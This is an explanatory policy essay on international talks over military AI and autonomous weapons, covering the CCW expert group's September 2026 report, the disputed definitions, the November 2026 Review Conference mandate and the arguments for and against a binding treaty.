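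The argument for speed was stronger when the main military powers supported the summits. A small group can justify leaving out most countries if it includes those with the most advanced systems. In 2023 both the United States and China supported REAIM, but by 2026 neither did. REAIM can still develop good practice among willing states, such as a common method for testing software before a joint operation, but that is a smaller achievement than setting norms for military AI in general.

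Moving all the talks to the UN would not bring the United States back, because it has rejected the recent texts both there and at REAIM. China might be easier to involve at the UN. It refused the last two REAIM texts but did not oppose or abstain on resolution 80/58. The texts differed in content as well as forum, so this is only weak evidence that China prefers the UN.

The United States and China may also deal with each other directly. Geiss pointed to a September 2026 proposal for an alert system between them, covering AI safety problems that could threaten national security. Such a system could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if one side's software malfunctioned during a crisis and the other mistook the result for an attack. It would do little to help a third country influence how either power chooses targets.

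### The gap between separate talks

The UN discusses autonomous weapons and other military AI in separate talks. Resolution 79/239 told Guterres to leave autonomous weapons aside, yet states still named autonomy in the use of force as a priority in their replies. The subjects are hard to keep apart in practice. For example, a program might pick out a vehicle and leave an officer ten seconds to approve the strike. This system falls under the talks on other military AI because a human makes the decision. If the army removes the approval step, the same program becomes part of an autonomous weapon and moves to the other talks, although the risk of misidentifying the vehicle is the same.

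Holding the June exchanges in Geneva could limit overlap with the talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats there have spent a decade on those weapons and, as Bruun and colleagues suggest, may be better placed to make the two sets of talks complement each other. The drawback is that some states have no mission in Geneva, while all of them have one in New York.

The UN also handles civilian AI separately from military AI. Its new 40-member scientific panel has a mandate to study the opportunities and risks of AI, but only for non-military uses. Armed forces increasingly adapt commercial models, so the panel could examine why a model invents facts when summarising medical records, but not how well it works when an intelligence officer uses the same model to summarise intercepted calls.

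## The treaty on autonomous weapons and its 2026 deadline

States will almost certainly miss the 2026 deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, they agreed to spend two more years on an instrument that may not be binding. A clear majority of them had wanted to start negotiating a treaty.

### How the Geneva process works

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. Most of its rules are in five protocols on particular weapons or hazards, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add a sixth protocol.

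The parties decide by consensus, so a majority cannot impose rules on the large military powers, which is partly why those powers take part. The consensus rule also makes new law rare. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The latest protocol, from 2003, is about clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

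The parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and held three informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. The Group of Governmental Experts followed in 2017. It prepares texts and recommendations, but only the parties can turn them into a mandate or a protocol. Both the group and the parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal at either stage.

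For 2024 to 2026, the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands calls this "a carefully crafted formula" in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Austria could treat the elements as draft treaty articles while Russia treated them as possible guidance, without either having to concede. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a single draft, known as the rolling text, over 30 days of formal meetings.

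### Pressure from New York

Guterres and Spoljaric made a joint appeal in October 2023. That December, the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241 by 152 votes to 4, asking Guterres to collect states' views. His 2024 report repeated the call for a treaty by 2026. Human Rights Watch responded that states would have to open negotiations in a new forum to meet the deadline.

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3. The resolution set up consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. The consultations gave the more than sixty UN members outside the CCW a chance to speak, but they could not produce a treaty.

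In December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/57 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the earlier resolutions, voted against it. The modest text called on the CCW's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). In October 2026 the First Committee backed a further text with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. As of early December, no result of a vote in the full Assembly had been reported.

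These majorities overstate the support for a treaty, because a state can vote for more discussion without wanting new law. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil told the CCW that a group of 42 states, for which it spoke, was ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. The group sent its statement to the parties' annual meeting that November. The meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the number had risen to 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties. Those 70 were a majority of the parties, but even the full 76 were fewer than half the number of states that voted for the Assembly's resolutions.

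### The disputed words

Much of the group's work concerned the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, because this determines what any later rules would cover.

One dispute was over the word "lethal". Critics saw no reason to single out weapons that kill, since humanitarian law also protects people from injury and civilian property from destruction. A December 2025 draft by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2025) kept the word but added that a system still counted if someone used it only to injure people or destroy objects. The final definition covers a system "capable of" engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". A drone that can kill therefore remains covered when it destroys an empty lorry, but a weapon that could only injure people would seem to fall outside the definition.

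States also argued over whether the definition should require a system to identify targets as well as select and engage them. If an officer marks five vehicles on a screen and a missile chooses which one to hit, the missile selects the target, but its maker could argue that the officer identified it. One delegation wanted the definition to depend on who determines the target, according to a United Nations transcript. On this view, a human has made the critical judgement if the officer has already chosen the specific targets. The December 2025 draft included "identify", which In den Bosch had restored (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*), and the word is in the final text.

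The hardest question was whether the law already requires "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Delegations were still debating what the phrase meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). "Context-appropriate" means that the amount of control depends on the setting, so a weapon in a city would need more than one on the open sea. If control is already a legal duty, an army that gives it up breaks the law today. If it is only one way of obeying other rules, a weapon that reliably hits lawful targets may need no human control unless states agree a new rule. By January 2026, In den Bosch had moved the provision out of the section on existing law. Türkiye later insisted that it set no new legal standard, according to another United Nations transcript.

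### The report of September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. The report contains an agreed definition, limits on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, measures to reduce risk and provisions on accountability. It also affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. Because it ties control to compliance, it leaves open whether control is a separate duty. The limits are close to the narrow reading of Guterres's proposed ban, under which a weapon is illegal only if it has no lawful use.

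The definition may also be too broad. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, meaning parts the weapon needs in order to work. The final text refers to weapons and components "operating together". In den Bosch told delegations that the meaning was the same, but Aurel Sari disagrees in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a modern network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may confirm that it is a target, and the closest launcher may fire. Read literally, the definition could cover every part that can contribute, so a state might have to put an ordinary surveillance radar through a legal weapons review.

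Several provisions disappeared in the last days. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported text. The final version lost its references to:

- design and development
- ethical considerations
- predictability and reliability
- explainability and traceability

Its scope also narrowed from all of international law to humanitarian law. This could matter when police or border guards use such weapons outside an armed conflict, because humanitarian law generally does not apply there.

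The report also lacks two rules that the ICRC (2026) wanted in any treaty. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. The other would have limited other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and excluded buildings that become targets only because fighters are using them.

Delegates disagreed about what to do with the report when they met the following week to prepare for the Review Conference, which the parties hold about every five years. Austria argued that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing. The United States praised the report but wanted several more years to clarify how existing law applies, with subgroups for legal and technical questions. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High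 Contracting Parties*.

### The Review Conference

The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over who could speak. Russia objected to the established practice of letting observer organisations speak, in particular the European Union. Løvold (2026) had predicted this the day before in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. Russia had used similar tactics at a CCW meeting in 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*. The parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they held the whole week's talks informally. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen (2026) for *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that this deprived the conference of its mandate to review the convention. He added that many delegations increasingly see the EU as disruptive and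 hypocritical, because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine and much less about Gaza.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had more support, and early in the week a clear majority backed it. Other proposals would have started negotiations and left the legal form open, and one option was a five-year process with no binding result.

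*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the decisive meeting was closed, so his sequence of drafts, shown below, is more reliable than his reports of delegates' motives.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
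| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
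| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The majority had therefore given up a guaranteed treaty before the final argument over the verb "negotiate". Russia still objected to that word and to "prohibitions and restrictions", reportedly because its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The mandate runs through 2027 and 2028, and the parties must again agree by consensus on any outcome.

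Accounts of who blocked formal negotiations differ in emphasis. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia, while CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names the United States and Israel. Russia apparently made the last objections, but the United States had also opposed a specific mandate for a binding treaty, so formal negotiations might not have gone ahead even without Russia's objections.

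### Collapse or progress?

The Guardian reported that the talks had collapsed. Switzerland's foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ministry had reason to stress the positive, since a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, had chaired the conference. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but also of a glass half full or half empty (Associated Press, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years."

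The group's successive mandates give the optimists some support. In 2021 the parties asked it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations (2022)). In 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument, and now they want the instrument itself. A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted it five years later.

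The cybercrime committee, however, knew from the start that it was writing a convention, while the Geneva group does not know whether it is writing a treaty, a declaration or a mixture. This makes the lost references to a protocol and to prohibitions more important than the change of verb, since even a mandate to "negotiate" would have left every party with a veto.

Guterres asked states to conclude negotiations on the autonomous weapons treaty by 2026, although the Associated Press describes 2026 as the deadline for launching them. States have not begun negotiations.

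### The case against a treaty and the case for one

Russia argues that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that nobody has made a convincing case for extra restrictions. It accepts that humans should control such weapons but wants each state to decide how. India warns against stigmatising new technology and points out that states face different security threats. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Supporters value these weapons because they could work where an enemy jams communications.

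Opponents of a treaty also argue that autonomy could spare civilians. A remotely piloted drone that loses its radio link may crash or fly on blindly. A drone that recognises objects could still hit its target tank, or break off the attack if a bus drove into view. Testing would have to show whether real systems do this reliably, and results from a desert may not hold in a town.

Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules are too general. An army must take feasible precautions to protect civilians, but the law does not specify how large an area a weapon may search or for how many hours. Austria fears that each country will answer such questions for itself. Supporters also worry about accountability, since a court can try a commander but not a machine. And software that detects uniforms or rifles could easily fail to recognize that a soldier is surrendering or badly wounded, and is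 therefore no longer a lawful target.

It is unclear whether such weapons are already in use. Deen opens with drone attacks in Ukraine and Sudan but does not establish that any of those drones chose its own target. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover drones steered by human pilots. The Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that drones in one test had full authority to select and kill targets. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim and officially says it does not field such systems. The Associated Press reports that, according to activists, forces in conflict zones have deployed armed drones able to strike targets independently in only a few cases.

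A two-tier treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The argument that these weapons can be more precise is weaker against such a treaty than against a total ban, because a drone that reliably spares civilians could remain legal, with limits on where and how long it operates. Governments that expect to build the best systems still have reason to resist, because the limits would apply to them too.

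### Routes around the veto

Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. A single state could then no longer block the start of talks, but it might still be able to block a final agreement, because the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same way as the original convention, which states agreed by consensus.

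The General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Within a week, the treaty's supporters took the finished draft to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. But those who want rules on autonomous weapons have only a set of elements, which their opponents helped to weaken, rather than a finished draft.

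A group of willing states could also negotiate a treaty on their own. Canada led such a process on anti-personnel landmines after CCW parties tightened their rules in 1996 but did not agree on a ban, and states concluded a treaty the next year. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which produced a treaty in 2008. Rauf told Deen that a similar "Oslo Process" for autonomous weapons depends on whether the talks in 2027 and 2028 produce anything and, if they do not, whether the majority is willing to leave.

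That majority is divided over moving the subject out of the CCW. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against the move in September. Japan and South Korea also want to keep the subject in the CCW, largely because the major military powers take part.

The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. Such treaties can still influence countries that have not joined. The United States largely stopped using anti-personnel mines for decades, although it supplied them to Ukraine in 2024. Members can also leave when they feel threatened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the landmine treaty since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

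Autonomous weapons would be harder to control in this way. Inspectors can count landmines and watch soldiers destroy them, but a software update might turn a drone that needs human approval into one that does not. A treaty without the main producers could stop its members from buying or using certain systems and give investigators a standard for judging their conduct. But it would not oblige the states with the most advanced weapons to limit them or let anyone see how they work.
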